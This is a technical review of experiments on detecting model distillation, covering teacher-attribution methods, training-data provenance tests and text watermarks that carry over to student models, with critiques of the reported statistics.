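The method also did less well when it had to decide whether a student was trained on one particular teacher's outputs. Shi and colleagues tested 30 pairs, of which 10 were real matches, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 67% of pairs. The test was right for 74% with 10 pictures, 86% with 50 and 80% with 100.

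Detection also depends on how strongly the student imitated its teacher. When λ, the weight on the teacher's outputs in the distillation formula, was below 0.5, a student's outputs could be as close to those of an independent model with the student's architecture as to its teacher's. The test might therefore miss a model whose developer gave the teacher's answers only a small weight in training.

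### Classifiers trained on generated pictures

A student may also perform a different task from its teacher. For example, a company might use someone else's text-to-image model to generate thousands of pictures of animals, then train an animal classifier on them. The generator's owner cannot compare the two models' outputs directly, because one produces pictures and the other produces labels.

Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Training Data Provenance Verification*, propose a test for this case. The owner generates two sets of labelled pictures with different descriptions, such as "a cat" and "a photo of a cat". The owner trains a shadow classifier on the first set, then measures the accuracy of both the shadow and the suspect on batches from the second. If the suspect does much worse than the shadow, the owner concludes that it learned from other pictures. If not, the owner concludes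 that it trained on the generator's pictures. The test statistic is

$$G=\frac{\text{shadow's mean accuracy}-\text{suspect's mean accuracy}}{\text{standard deviation of the shadow's batch accuracies}}$$

With the 40 batches used for CIFAR-10, the test clears a suspect only if *G* is above about 2.87. For example, if the shadow averages 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points across batches, the suspect must average below about 81% for the test to clear it.

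This reverses the usual burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the suspect does not perform unusually badly, and the owner treats a failure to reject it as proof of guilt. The test's 5% significance level therefore limits the risk of clearing a guilty suspect, but nothing limits the risk of accusing an innocent one. A developer who trained a classifier on real photographs could fail the test because the classifier is excellent. The theory behind the method does not rule this out. Xie and colleagues show that the largest possible gap in accuracy is smaller for two models trained on the same generator's pictures than for models with different sources, but models with different sources can still have a small gap.

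On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on images from each of four generators and another 64 on real photographs. Each generator's owner then tested all 320 classifiers. The test caught every classifier trained on images from the owner's generator and produced only four false accusations in 1,024 comparisons with the others.

On larger images from 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell to 78.6%. In each comparison, four out of five classifiers had not been trained on the given model's outputs, so a test that never flagged any classifier would have scored 80%. The published averages imply that the test flagged about 74% of the classifiers that had been trained on those outputs and about 20% of those that had not. Because there were four times as many classifiers in the second group, about half of the flags were wrong.

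The method also flagged 57 of 64 classifiers that had been trained on another model's outputs and then further trained on real photographs. It flagged every classifier trained on an equal mix of real and generated CIFAR-10 pictures. These results are weaker evidence because the test flags models by default.

The owner can also train comparison classifiers on other sources to learn how innocent models score. An earlier method by Han and colleagues does this, learning to separate classifiers trained on one generator's pictures from those trained on others'. When Xie and colleagues tested it on the ImageNet pictures, it was right only 67% of the time. All of its comparison classifiers had the same architecture, and Xie and colleagues think it had learned features of that architecture that the suspect models, which had different architectures, did not share.

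## Experiments that compare a language model with candidate teachers

A language model's reply contains much more information than a classifier's label. Two models may both solve an arithmetic problem correctly, but one lists numbered steps while the other explains its reasoning in conversational prose. An investigator can put the same questions to a suspected student model and several candidate teachers, then check which teacher's replies the student's most resemble. This method doesn't require a watermark. Since 2025, several groups have tested it on students whose teachers they already knew.

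### Shared words and shared grammar

The simplest approach is to count the words that two models' outputs have in common. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Who Taught You That?* on students built from GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model. They trained each student to summarise texts, answer questions or follow instructions, using outputs from one of five teachers (two Llama 3 models, two Mistral models and Gemma 2).

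Wadhwa and colleagues found that word similarity did not identify a student's teacher. On a set of science questions, students of Llama-3-8B had a word similarity of 0.54 with their real teacher and 0.56 with both Llama-3-70B and Mixtral. Correct answers to the same question have to use many of the same words, whoever wrote them. Word similarity had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.53 for picking out the teacher, which is no better than guessing. They also measured how well each teacher predicted the students' text, expecting the real teacher to do best, but this failed too. Gemma, for example, was poor at predicting film-review summaries by its own student.

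They had more success after replacing each word with its part of speech. "The film tells a story" and "A nurse opened the door" both become "determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun". They collected the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' writing, trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by these patterns, and applied it to the students' text. For comparison, they trained one classifier on sequences of up to four words and another based on BERT. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

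| Task | Grammatical patterns | Word sequences | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| Medical summaries | 71% | 68% | 55% |
| Film-review summaries | 54% | 44% | 40% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69% | 56% | 44% |
| OpenBookQA | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| QuaRel | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| Following instructions | 55% | 56% | 51% |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for three of the tasks, with the same ranking.)

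Classifying by grammar was only about six points more accurate on average than classifying by word sequences, so words also contain evidence of the teacher once a classifier has learned which ones matter. But the method was wrong about 40% of the time with only five candidates, and it cannot indicate that none of them is the teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the practical implications of these accuracies as "a bit unclear".

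### Measuring what changed since an earlier checkpoint

Comparing how well a suspect predicts each teacher's text has a flaw, because some teachers write more predictable text than others. Rawat and colleagues correct for this with a baseline checkpoint. They use the loss, which is the average log-likelihood per token with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means better prediction. A candidate's score is the average drop in loss on its text between the baseline checkpoint and the suspect:

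$$\text{score}(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\ell_{\text{baseline}}(T(x_i))-\ell_{\text{suspect}}(T(x_i))\bigr]$$

Here *T*(*xᵢ*) is candidate *T*'s answer to prompt *xᵢ*. Suppose there are two candidates with these losses:

| Text written by | Baseline's loss | Suspect's loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A is the more likely teacher because the suspect's loss, relative to the baseline, fell six times as much on A's text as on B's. The suspect's loss alone would favor B, since its loss of 0.80 on B's text corresponds to a typical probability of 45% per token, compared with 33% for A's text. But the baseline already gave B's text 43%, so B's writing is easy to predict even without training on it.

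Rawat and colleagues tested this on the 19 students they had retained from an original 24. The candidates were the three real teachers and Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students. They tested each student on prompts from the mathematics collection that it had not trained on. The table shows how often each method identified the right teacher. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

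| Method | Students of Llama-3.3-70B | Students of Qwen3-8B | Students of GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Suspect's likelihood alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood adjusted for how well the text compresses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drop in loss from the baseline | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Always answering "Llama" would produce the same result as the third method, so the method's perfect score in the first column is not evidence that it can identify a teacher. The results for shared word sequences may be uninformative for the same reason.

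The baseline method was also consistent from one prompt to the next. For some students, the true teacher ranked first among four candidates on all 200 prompts, which would happen by luck with a probability of 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹ (the p-value). The method worked with as few as 32 training examples. When Rawat and colleagues used programming prompts to test students trained on mathematics, it still identified the right teacher every time.

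They then tested the method on seven models trained by other people. DeepSeek had distilled six of them from R1, and another group had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's outputs. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all seven on both sets of prompts, from ten candidates that included models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A method biased towards R1 would have done equally well on these models, but the controlled experiments with three different teachers make such a bias less likely.

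### Was there a teacher at all?

Choosing the best candidate is easier than deciding whether any of them taught the suspect. To decide whether any did, Rawat and colleagues use the margin between the top two scores. In the example above, A leads B by 0.25. If A were missing from the list and a third candidate scored 0.02, B would lead by only 0.03, and a suitable threshold on the margin would stop the investigator from accusing B.

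They tested each of the 19 students with both prompt sets, once with its true teacher among the candidates and once without, for a total of 76 cases. Always answering "no" would be right in half of them. They set the threshold on some of the cases and applied it to the rest:

- When the students had a base model that was absent from the calibration cases, 63 of 76 decisions were correct (82.9%).
- When the students had a teacher that was absent from those cases, only 46 were correct (60.5%).

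Rawat and colleagues also require the margin to exceed the threshold by a statistically significant amount on both prompt sets, and the same teacher to be named each time, before they call a model distilled. Under this stricter rule, they detected all 12 students of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B. After they removed the true teacher, the rule produced no false detections with unfamiliar base models. With unfamiliar teachers, it produced five false detections among the 19 students, four of them for students of GPT-OSS-120B.

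The size of the margin depends mostly on the teacher. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write out their reasoning, which changes a student a great deal, while Llama changes its students less. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students may therefore be too low for the others. The false detections may occur because a student of GPT-OSS learns to write reasoning traces in general. It probably predicts Qwen3's traces better than it did before training, so Qwen3 ranks first when GPT-OSS is removed from the candidates.

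Results on real models also depended on calibration. The best threshold from the controlled experiments was right in only 15 of 28 cases involving the seven R1 students. When Rawat and colleagues instead calibrated on six of these students and tested the seventh, 26 of 28 decisions were correct. The stricter rule then detected six of the seven students and made no false detections when R1 was missing. A provider could distill several students from its own model and use them to set the threshold. An outsider could do the same with an open teacher, but doing it with a closed one might breach the provider's terms.

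### Conditions that break the baseline method

Rawat and colleagues' method identified 100% of R1's students when it used R1's reasoning traces and final answers, but none when it used only the final answers. They conclude that the traces are critical. However, the method also identified all seven of the Llama teacher's students, and that teacher supplied no traces. The mismatch between the text R1's students were trained on and the text used to test them may therefore matter more than the absence of traces. R1's students had learned to begin their replies with long reasoning, so training probably made them less likely to reply with a bare answer.

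If that is right, a provider that hides its model's reasoning should test the suspect model with the answers and summaries that customers received. This test might still miss a copier who used a helper model to reconstruct the hidden reasoning.

Giving a teacher unusual instructions can also make it harder to identify. Llama-3.3-70B normally sets out mathematics under headings such as "Step 1", which appeared in all 200 of its answers in one sample. Rawat and colleagues told it to follow a format that suppresses these headings, then trained four students on its answers. The method identified Llama as the teacher of only two. When they gave each candidate a few of the student's answers to imitate before collecting its text, the method identified Llama for three.

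A poor baseline can also make the method fail. For a Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct student taught by GPT-OSS-120B, the method worked when the baseline was an instruction-tuned Llama model (one its developer had trained to answer requests) but failed with Llama models that had only been pretrained. Some suspected models have no suitable earlier version to use as a baseline, and Rawat and colleagues found their results for GPT-OSS hard to interpret for this reason.

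Despite its "black-box" label, the method requires the probabilities that the suspect and baseline models assign to text written by a third model. Anyone can compute these probabilities if the models' weights are published, but an ordinary chat service does not provide them. Only the candidate teachers can be black boxes, because the investigator needs just their answers.

### An independent retest

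A test by another group is valuable because OpenAI, which has an interest in these disputes, employs one of the paper's authors and helped to fund the work. Jang, Kim and colleagues (*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, 2026) applied the method to 12 public models that various groups had built from two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten of these models had been trained further without new R1 text, mostly by reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues also tested the grammar classifier and a text-only method of their own. The table shows how many of the 12 models each method traced to R1, out of ten candidate teachers.

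| Method | Mathematics prompts (two sets) | Conversation prompts (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, baseline from before the R1 training | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Rawat and colleagues, baseline already trained on R1's outputs | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Jang and colleagues | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |

With the right baseline and mathematics prompts, the method of Rawat and colleagues still identified the teacher correctly in every case after the later training. With conversation prompts, it failed even on the two original R1 students, getting neither right on one set of prompts and only one right on the other, so the later training was not the main reason for the failure. The earlier success with programming prompts therefore does not mean that the method works with every kind of prompt.

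The second row shows that if the baseline has already learned from the teacher, the comparison measures only the changes that came afterwards. An outsider can easily choose such a baseline by mistake, since a developer may not disclose when it began to use another model's outputs.

Jang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on whether there was a teacher at all, using newly trained students. With unfamiliar teachers, and with the true teacher removed from the list, the baseline method made false detections for 10 of 19 mathematics students and 12 of 19 conversation students. For the conversation students, the threshold gave the right answer in half of the 76 cases. Jang and colleagues developed a competing method, but their results are consistent with Rawat and colleagues' own. The baseline method is much better at choosing between likely teachers than at supporting an accusation against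 a model that may have had no teacher.

### Comparing style without probabilities

Jang and colleagues designed their method for investigators who can see only text. Like Wadhwa and colleagues, they convert words to parts of speech, but they build an average profile of each candidate's patterns and discard those that all candidates use about equally. They then measure the distance *d* between the suspect's text and each profile, and compare it with how far the other candidates lie from the same profile:

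$$Z=\frac{d-\text{average distance of the other candidates}}{\text{spread of those distances}}$$

The method picks the teacher with the lowest *Z*. For example, if the suspect's distance from teacher A is 0.40, and the other candidates' distances from A average 0.50 with a spread of 0.05, then *Z* = −2. If the suspect's distance from teacher B is 0.35, and the others' distances from B average 0.36 with the same spread, then *Z* = −0.2. The suspect is closer to B, but B's style is ordinary and the other candidates are about as close to it. The suspect's resemblance to A is more unusual, so the method picks A. The other candidates serve as the basis for comparison, as the baseline checkpoint does for Rawat and colleagues.

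In the controlled experiments, this method detected 18 of 19 mathematics students and 15 of 19 conversation students. It made no false detections when the true teacher was missing, even with unfamiliar teachers. That is encouraging, but a test with a 5% false positive rate would still make no false detections in 38 independent cases about one time in seven.

The teacher's stylistic trace seems to survive later training. Jang and colleagues followed 13 public series of models through their published training stages, with teachers that included R1, GPT-4o and Mixtral. In every series, the model's style moved towards the teacher's during distillation, and after all later stages it was still closer to the teacher's than it had been at the start. However, none of these developers was trying to hide the distillation, and Jang and colleagues have not tested the method against one who was.

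In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as one of authorship. They adapt copies of a language model so that each specialises in predicting text from one model family, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. To attribute a text, they compare the copies' predictions token by token and limit the influence of any single token. The investigator needs probabilities only from these copies, so the suspect model can be a closed service.

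With five model families, the method correctly identified the source of 99.7% of texts similar to its training data. Accuracy was 98.0% on new subjects, 84.3% on newer versions of the models and 74.3% when both were new. Ko and colleagues also tested it on text from published student models with known teachers, and it identified the right teacher for every student. The lower accuracy on newer versions matters because a rival will probably have trained on a provider's latest model. The provider can avoid this problem by retraining the method on text from that model.

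### Close relatives, second teachers and rewritten text

Text-only methods have trouble when several candidates learned from the same source. Jang and colleagues tested seven models trained on R1's outputs, first with ten candidates and then with the other six models added as candidates. Their own method named R1 for all seven with the first list but for only one with the longer list. Every other text-only method they tried also named R1 for only one with the longer list, while the baseline method of Rawat and colleagues still named it for six. An investigator who has only text may therefore be able to tell that a suspect learned from either R1 or one of its students, but not which.

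A second teacher's style can quickly replace the first's. Jang and colleagues trained 18 students further on up to 800 answers from a different teacher, testing two new teachers separately for each student. Their method identified the new teacher in 29 of 36 cases after 80 answers and in all 36 after 200. The attribution did not change for any student that continued training with its original teacher.

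In a similar experiment with 1,000 answers, they removed the second teacher from the list to see whether the first would reappear. The first teacher ranked top for all 18 students near the start of the second round, but for only six at the end, as expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. The second round also affected the baseline method, which named the second teacher for 14 of the 18 students by the end.

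A copier can therefore mislead investigators with little effort by training on the forbidden teacher first and then on a few hundred answers from a permitted one. Students' scores on two mathematics tests rose by about 14 points when the second teacher was at least as strong as the first, and fell by 10 to 14 points when it was weaker. A copier who already has a permitted teacher of equal strength has less reason to use a forbidden one. However, Jang and colleagues measured these scores only after the full second round, and the shorter round that is enough to mislead the test might lower scores less.

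A model can also have more than one teacher at the same time. The instruction data for Dream-7B, an open model, included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model's style moved towards both. A method that can name only one teacher would miss the other.

If one model writes the answers and another rewords them before a student model is trained on them, the student might resemble the first model, the second or neither. Rawat and colleagues do not settle which, and the only direct evidence here comes from a small experiment with shadow models.

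### Testing one suspected teacher with shadow models

A provider usually has a specific teacher in mind, namely its own model. Chen and Du designed their shadow-model test for this situation. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspects and shadows all started from Llama-3.2-3B. For each of 500 questions, they measured how well each shadow predicted the teacher's reasoning, which gave them one range of values for the 50 distilled shadows and another for the 50 independent ones. The suspect's value *gᵢ* on question *i* then counts for or against distillation:

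$$\Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{500}\log\frac{p(g_i\mid\text{distilled})}{p(g_i\mid\text{independent})}$$

A single question provides very little evidence. Suppose the distilled shadows average −0.50 on a question and the independent ones −0.56, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. A suspect that scores −0.50 fits the first group only 1.2 times as well as the second. But if all 500 questions were like this and gave independent evidence, Λ would average 90 for distilled models and −90 for independent ones, with a standard deviation of about 13, so the two groups would practically never overlap.

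Applied to one question at a time, the test had an AUC of 0.67 and caught fewer than 10% of distilled cases at a 5% false positive rate. With all 500 questions combined, it completely separated distilled cases from the others and caught every distilled case at the 0.02 significance level.

Chen and Du report a false positive rate of 0.02, but this number is not very informative because they estimated it by comparing each of 50 independent shadows with the other 49, and one of the 50 must score highest. Their rates for smaller pools likewise equal one divided by the number of shadows. Even if a test flags none of 50 independent models, its true false positive rate could be almost 6%.

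The study is a conference poster covering one main pairing of teacher and base model and one set of questions. A second pairing, of two Qwen models, gave an even larger separation.

Chen and Du trained suspects on reworded traces to see whether this would prevent detection. Λ fell when the teacher reworded its own reasoning and fell further when a Mistral model reworded it. Using 20 shadows of each kind, the test still flagged every suspect at the 0.05 level. Rewording the traces once therefore did not prevent detection, at least when the investigator knew which questions the suspect had trained on.

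One version of the test does not need probabilities. It counts how often the suspect's most likely next token matches the teacher's, and it separated the groups equally well. Chen and Du call this version black-box, but it requires the suspect to continue a reply from any point in the teacher's text, which some chat services do not allow.

### Finding the prompts behind the training data

A provider's logs contain the prompts that each customer sent, so evidence that a suspect model trained on one customer's prompts would help connect the model to that customer's account. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to detect whether a model trained on a given question, using only the question and not the teacher's reply. They fine-tuned models on 80% of a set of questions with reasoning traces and held out the other 20% for comparison.

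The usual tests of membership, which measure how well the model predicts the question itself, were close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues instead let the model answer and look at how confident it is. A model tends to choose its words with near certainty when it has trained on the question. Their score is an average over those of the first 300 tokens whose probability *p* is below 1:

$$\text{score}=\text{average of }(1-p)^{0.6}$$

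A token with a probability of 0.99 contributes 0.06, and one with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.66. A low score therefore suggests that the question was in the training data.

For a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on the s1 collection, the AUC was 0.918, and the test detected 47% of the training questions at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, a provider that checked 1,000 logged prompts would expect about 470 flags if the suspect had trained on all of them and about 10 if it had trained on none. But performance varied widely between collections, and the AUC for the same model was 0.728 on a collection called LIMO and only 0.649 on s1.1. The method still did better than the alternatives when the developer had paraphrased the questions before training.

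The result depends on the questions, not on which model answered them. A developer whose own model answered the same public questions would probably get a similar result, so a provider needs prompts that only the suspected customer is likely to have used. The provider also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to its own replies.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies itself and learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to each token. *Policy Alignment* (2026) tries to identify the prompts used in this training. The investigator needs the student's complete next-token probabilities from before and after distillation, at least the teacher's most likely tokens and their probabilities at each position, and a separate set of prompts already known to be in or out of the training data. A developer auditing its own model could provide all of this, but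 a competitor investigating that model could rarely obtain it. The experiments on style and likelihood mostly concern students trained to imitate a teacher's finished text, so they give little reason to expect the same success with students trained on-policy.

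## Experiments with watermarked outputs

A provider can watermark its model's answers with a faint statistical pattern that only the holder of a secret key can measure, rather than rely on traits the model happens to have, as comparisons with candidate teachers do. Backdoor watermarks for classifiers often failed to transfer to surrogate models because they depended on strange inputs that copiers never sent. A text watermark is present in the ordinary answers that a copier collects, so a student model trained on them may learn it.

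### How a secret key marks text

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) proposed the scheme that most later experiments use. Before the model writes each token, a formula uses the secret key and the preceding token or tokens to select a random-looking part of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens. The software then adds a bonus to the score of every green token before the model converts its scores into probabilities.

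For example, after "She sat on the", a model might give "sofa" and "chair" a probability of 50% each. If only "sofa" is green, a bonus of 2 raises its probability to 88%. With a different preceding word or a different key, "chair" might be green instead. The bonus has much less effect when one word is already very likely. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 99.9% after "The capital of France is", giving every other token the same bonus lowers that only to 99.3%. The watermark is therefore weaker in predictable text.

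Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were green at each position and count them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about 10 of 20 tokens in unmarked text should be green. The probability of getting 16 or more by chance is about 0.006, which is the p-value. For longer texts, with *G* green tokens out of *T* and a green share of γ, the test uses

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

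A student's outputs favor green tokens much less strongly than the teacher's, so the test needs far more text. Suppose 51% of a student's tokens are green. The p-value is 0.26 for a sample of 1,000 tokens, which is too high to count as evidence, but it falls to about 10⁻¹⁰ for a sample of 100,000.

Other schemes avoid distorting the model's probabilities. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on one by Aaronson and Kirchner, in which the key and the preceding tokens assign each candidate token *v* a number *Rᵥ* between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token probability *pᵥ*, the software picks the token with the largest value of

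$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose one token has a probability of 80% and a number of 0.5, and another has 20% and 0.9. Their values are 0.42 and 0.59, so the less likely token is chosen. Over all possible keys, it would be chosen exactly 20% of the time, as it would without a watermark. The detector recomputes each chosen token's number, *R*, and adds up −ln(1 − *R*), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text. A drawback is that the same question always gets the same answer under a given key. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

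In all these schemes, the number of preceding tokens in the formula (the window) has a large effect on what a student can learn.

### From marked images to marked text

Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced "radioactive" data in 2020. They altered images imperceptibly so that classifiers trained on them would carry a measurable trace. According to Chang and colleagues, the trace was detectable even when only 1% of the training data was marked.

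In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether text watermarks have the same effect. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, totaling about 14 million tokens, using a green-token watermark with a window of two. They also generated text the same way without the watermark. They mixed the two to make six training sets of equal size, ranging from 0% to 100% watermarked text, and fine-tuned the original Llama-7B on each.

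Counting all the green tokens in a student's replies works poorly. The green tokens after one pair of words are unrelated to those after another pair, so the student can only inherit preferences for pairs it saw in training. Sander and colleagues therefore counted a token only if the words before it also appeared in marked text from the teacher. When they had the student's next-token scores, they fed it marked text and checked whether the token it predicted at each position was green. When they had only its replies, they had it generate about 1.5 million tokens and counted roughly 600,000.

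The results also depended on whether the owner had kept the answers used in training:

| Access to the student | Owner has the training answers | Owner has only other marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token scores | *p* below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | *p* below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Replies only | *p* below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | *p* below 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked |

A provider investigating a rival's chatbot is usually in the situation shown in the bottom right cell. Narrowing down which answers were used in training helps even if the provider cannot identify them exactly. When 5% of the training text was watermarked and the student's scores were available, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ if one in a thousand of the tested texts had been used in training, and about 10⁻¹⁶ if one in twenty had.

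Repeated text can make a watermark test falsely flag a model that never trained on marked text. The owner often prompts the suspect model with marked text, and a model that repeats phrases from its prompt also repeats the mark. In the replies-only test, Sander and colleagues found that such a false alarm could be extreme, with an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never seen marked text in training. When they counted each combination of window and token only once and ignored windows that appeared in the prompt, the average p-value for such models rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A tiny p-value from a watermark test is therefore meaningless unless the investigator has corrected for repetition.

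**Wider windows.** In a separate experiment with only watermarked training text, the typical p-value for the student's replies rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window to 10⁻¹⁰ with two tokens and 0.04 with four. The teacher's text remained about as easy to recognise with four tokens as with two. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 30,000 one-token windows but 900 million two-token windows, so each two-token window appears much less often in the student's training text. A watermark that reliably identifies a provider's text may therefore be hard to detect in models trained on that text.

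The trace was also weaker in languages other than that of the watermarked text. For a student model trained on watermarked English text, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in other languages.

### Choosing marks that a student will learn

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme favours every green token equally, whether or not a student is likely to learn from it. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) try to choose the tokens that will most affect a student. Despite the paper's title, their method is a watermark in Lukas and colleagues' sense, because it alters the teacher's answers.

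The provider cannot know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. Let *S* be the set of green tokens at some position and *qₜ* the proxy's probability for token *t*. The provider adds a multiple of the following quantity to the teacher's score for *t*:

$$\Delta_t=q_t\bigl(\mathbf{1}[t\in S]-L\bigr),\qquad L=\sum_{s\in S}q_s$$

The term **1**[*t* ∈ *S*] is 1 if *t* is green and 0 if not, and *L* is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. Suppose there are only four possible next tokens:

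| Token | Proxy's probability | Green? | Equal bonus | Antidistillation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.50 | yes | 1 | +0.20 |
| "then" | 0.30 | no | 0 | −0.18 |
| "hence" | 0.10 | yes | 1 | +0.04 |
| "thus" | 0.10 | no | 0 | −0.06 |

Here *L* is 0.6, so the score for "so" is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20. The ordinary watermark promotes the unlikely word "hence" as strongly as "so". The new method mainly shifts the choice between the two most likely words, which should damage the answer less.

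The formula comes from estimating how much training on a token would raise *L*, the proxy's preference for green tokens. A training step on token *t* raises that token's score and lowers every token's score in proportion to its probability. A small increase in token *i*'s score changes *L* at a rate of *qᵢ*(**1**[*i* ∈ *S*] − *L*). Multiplying the two effects and adding over all tokens gives Δₜ minus a term that is the same for every *t* and so does not affect the choice. This assumes that training changes the scores of different tokens independently and equally easily. Xu and colleagues prove that this is true if only the proxy's final layer is trained, but it is an approximation for a full network.

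The experiments used GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a teacher with 7 billion parameters, and students from the Qwen and Llama families. At the same level of teacher accuracy, the new method lowered the student's p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. A further experiment ran 100 trials with each kind of watermark and 100 with unmarked text. In the hardest case, only the student's replies were available, not its training text, and the proxy came from a different model family. At a cut-off that flagged none of the 100 students trained on unmarked text, the new method detected 55% of the students trained on watermarked text, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark. Because only 100 students were trained on unmarked text, the true false positive rate could still be almost 3%.

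The watermarks made the teacher's answers much worse. In that comparison, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems with the new method and 66% with the ordinary watermark. It solved about 80% at a weaker setting and 52% at a stronger one. Strongly marked answers contained more mistakes and were sometimes repetitive. Few providers could serve such answers to all their customers, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking only replies to accounts suspected of copying. That would leave less marked text to detect, since a copier might combine those replies with unmarked ones from other accounts.

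Xu and colleagues also tested conversations from the OASST1 collection and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They measured quality on OASST1 by the probability the unmarked teacher assigned to the marked replies, and on MBPP by how many of the teacher's programs ran correctly. On both, the new method gave stronger detection than the ordinary watermark at the same quality when they tested the student on text it had not trained on. When they used the student's training text, the two methods did about equally well on MBPP. The advantage seems to matter most when the provider does not know which answers the copier used.

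### Detecting the mark through a probe model

Counting green tokens gives useful evidence only where the same windows recur. Chang and colleagues at Meta developed a test that uses all of the text in a suspect model's replies. The test still needs only text from the suspect, but the provider must be able to generate watermarked text with its teacher model.

**Turning text into gradients.** The investigator briefly trains a small model unrelated to the watermark, called the probe, on unmarked answers from the teacher, then freezes its weights. For each of the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions, the investigator calculates a gradient, which lists how the probe's trainable weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. The investigator averages these gradients, then computes an average gradient in the same way for the answers that the teacher writes under the true key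 and under each of 999 decoy keys.

If the suspect model learned some of the true key's biases, its answers should shift the probe slightly in the same direction as the teacher's answers do under that key.

Every key's gradient is at first similar to the suspect's, because most of each gradient reflects the subject, the layout and ordinary English, which all models share. Removing this shared part makes the true key easier to distinguish. Suppose a gradient has three components, for the task, the true key and a decoy key. The suspect's gradient is (10, 1, 0), the true key's is (8, 1, 0) and the decoy's is (8, 0, 1). The suspect's cosine similarity is almost 1.00 with the true key and 0.99 with the decoy. Removing the task component changes these similarities to 1 and 0.

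Real gradients have no such labels, so Chang and colleagues collected answers from 43 published models, each at three levels of randomness, and found the 100 directions in which their gradients varied most. They removed these directions from the gradients of the suspect and of every key.

The investigator then ranks the true key and the decoys by how closely each matches the suspect, and calculates the p-value from the true key's rank as described earlier.

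Generating the answers for all 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor. The provider can reuse these answers for every suspect model, and each test then takes about 1.6 hours. A large provider could easily test many models.

For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned 24 kinds of student model on 1,900 marked mathematical reasoning traces. They trained 50 students of each kind, or 1,200 for each window size. They compared their test with the token count developed by Sander and colleagues:

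| Window | Gradient test, 1% false positives | Gradient test, 0.1% | Token count, 1% | Token count, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 86% | 79% | 52% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 78% | 66% | 29% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 65% | 45% | 7% | 1.3% |

The older test can do better than it does in this table. Chang and colleagues also tried a version that gives more weight to positions where the teacher had a real choice of words. In a smaller comparison with a window of one token, this weighting raised the older test's detection rate from 28% to 60% at a 0.1% false positive rate. The gradient test still did better in every comparison, but by a smaller margin.

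The gradient test mostly missed students that had learned little mathematics. Chang and colleagues conclude that a copier can avoid detection only by giving up the ability it wanted. But students built on Qwen3-8B-Base scored about 87% on GSM8K, and with a window of three tokens the strictest test caught only 24% of them. Their score includes whatever the base model could already do, so they may have learned little from the traces. The token count did much better than the gradient test on one small Gemma model, catching 88% of its students with a window of one, compared with 7%. A provider would have reason to run both tests and correct for using two.

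The test worked with four different teachers, but not equally well. With a window of three and a 0.1% false positive rate, it detected every student of a Llama teacher but only 30% of GPT-OSS-120B's students. It also worked with three other watermarks, including Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

### How much marked text a student needs

The detection rates above come from students trained entirely on marked traces. With a window of three and a 1% false positive rate, Chang and colleagues did no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces were marked, but caught over 90% of students when 75% or more were. If a company combines one provider's answers with much more text from other sources, the marked share could easily be too low for this test to work.

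Sander and colleagues had detected a 10% share of marked text from replies alone, using the older test. They had trained all of the student's weights on 100,000 examples instead of 1,900, and their watermark used a strong green-token bonus and a window of two. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that whether a test works depends not only on the percentage of marked text but also on its amount and how the student learns from it.

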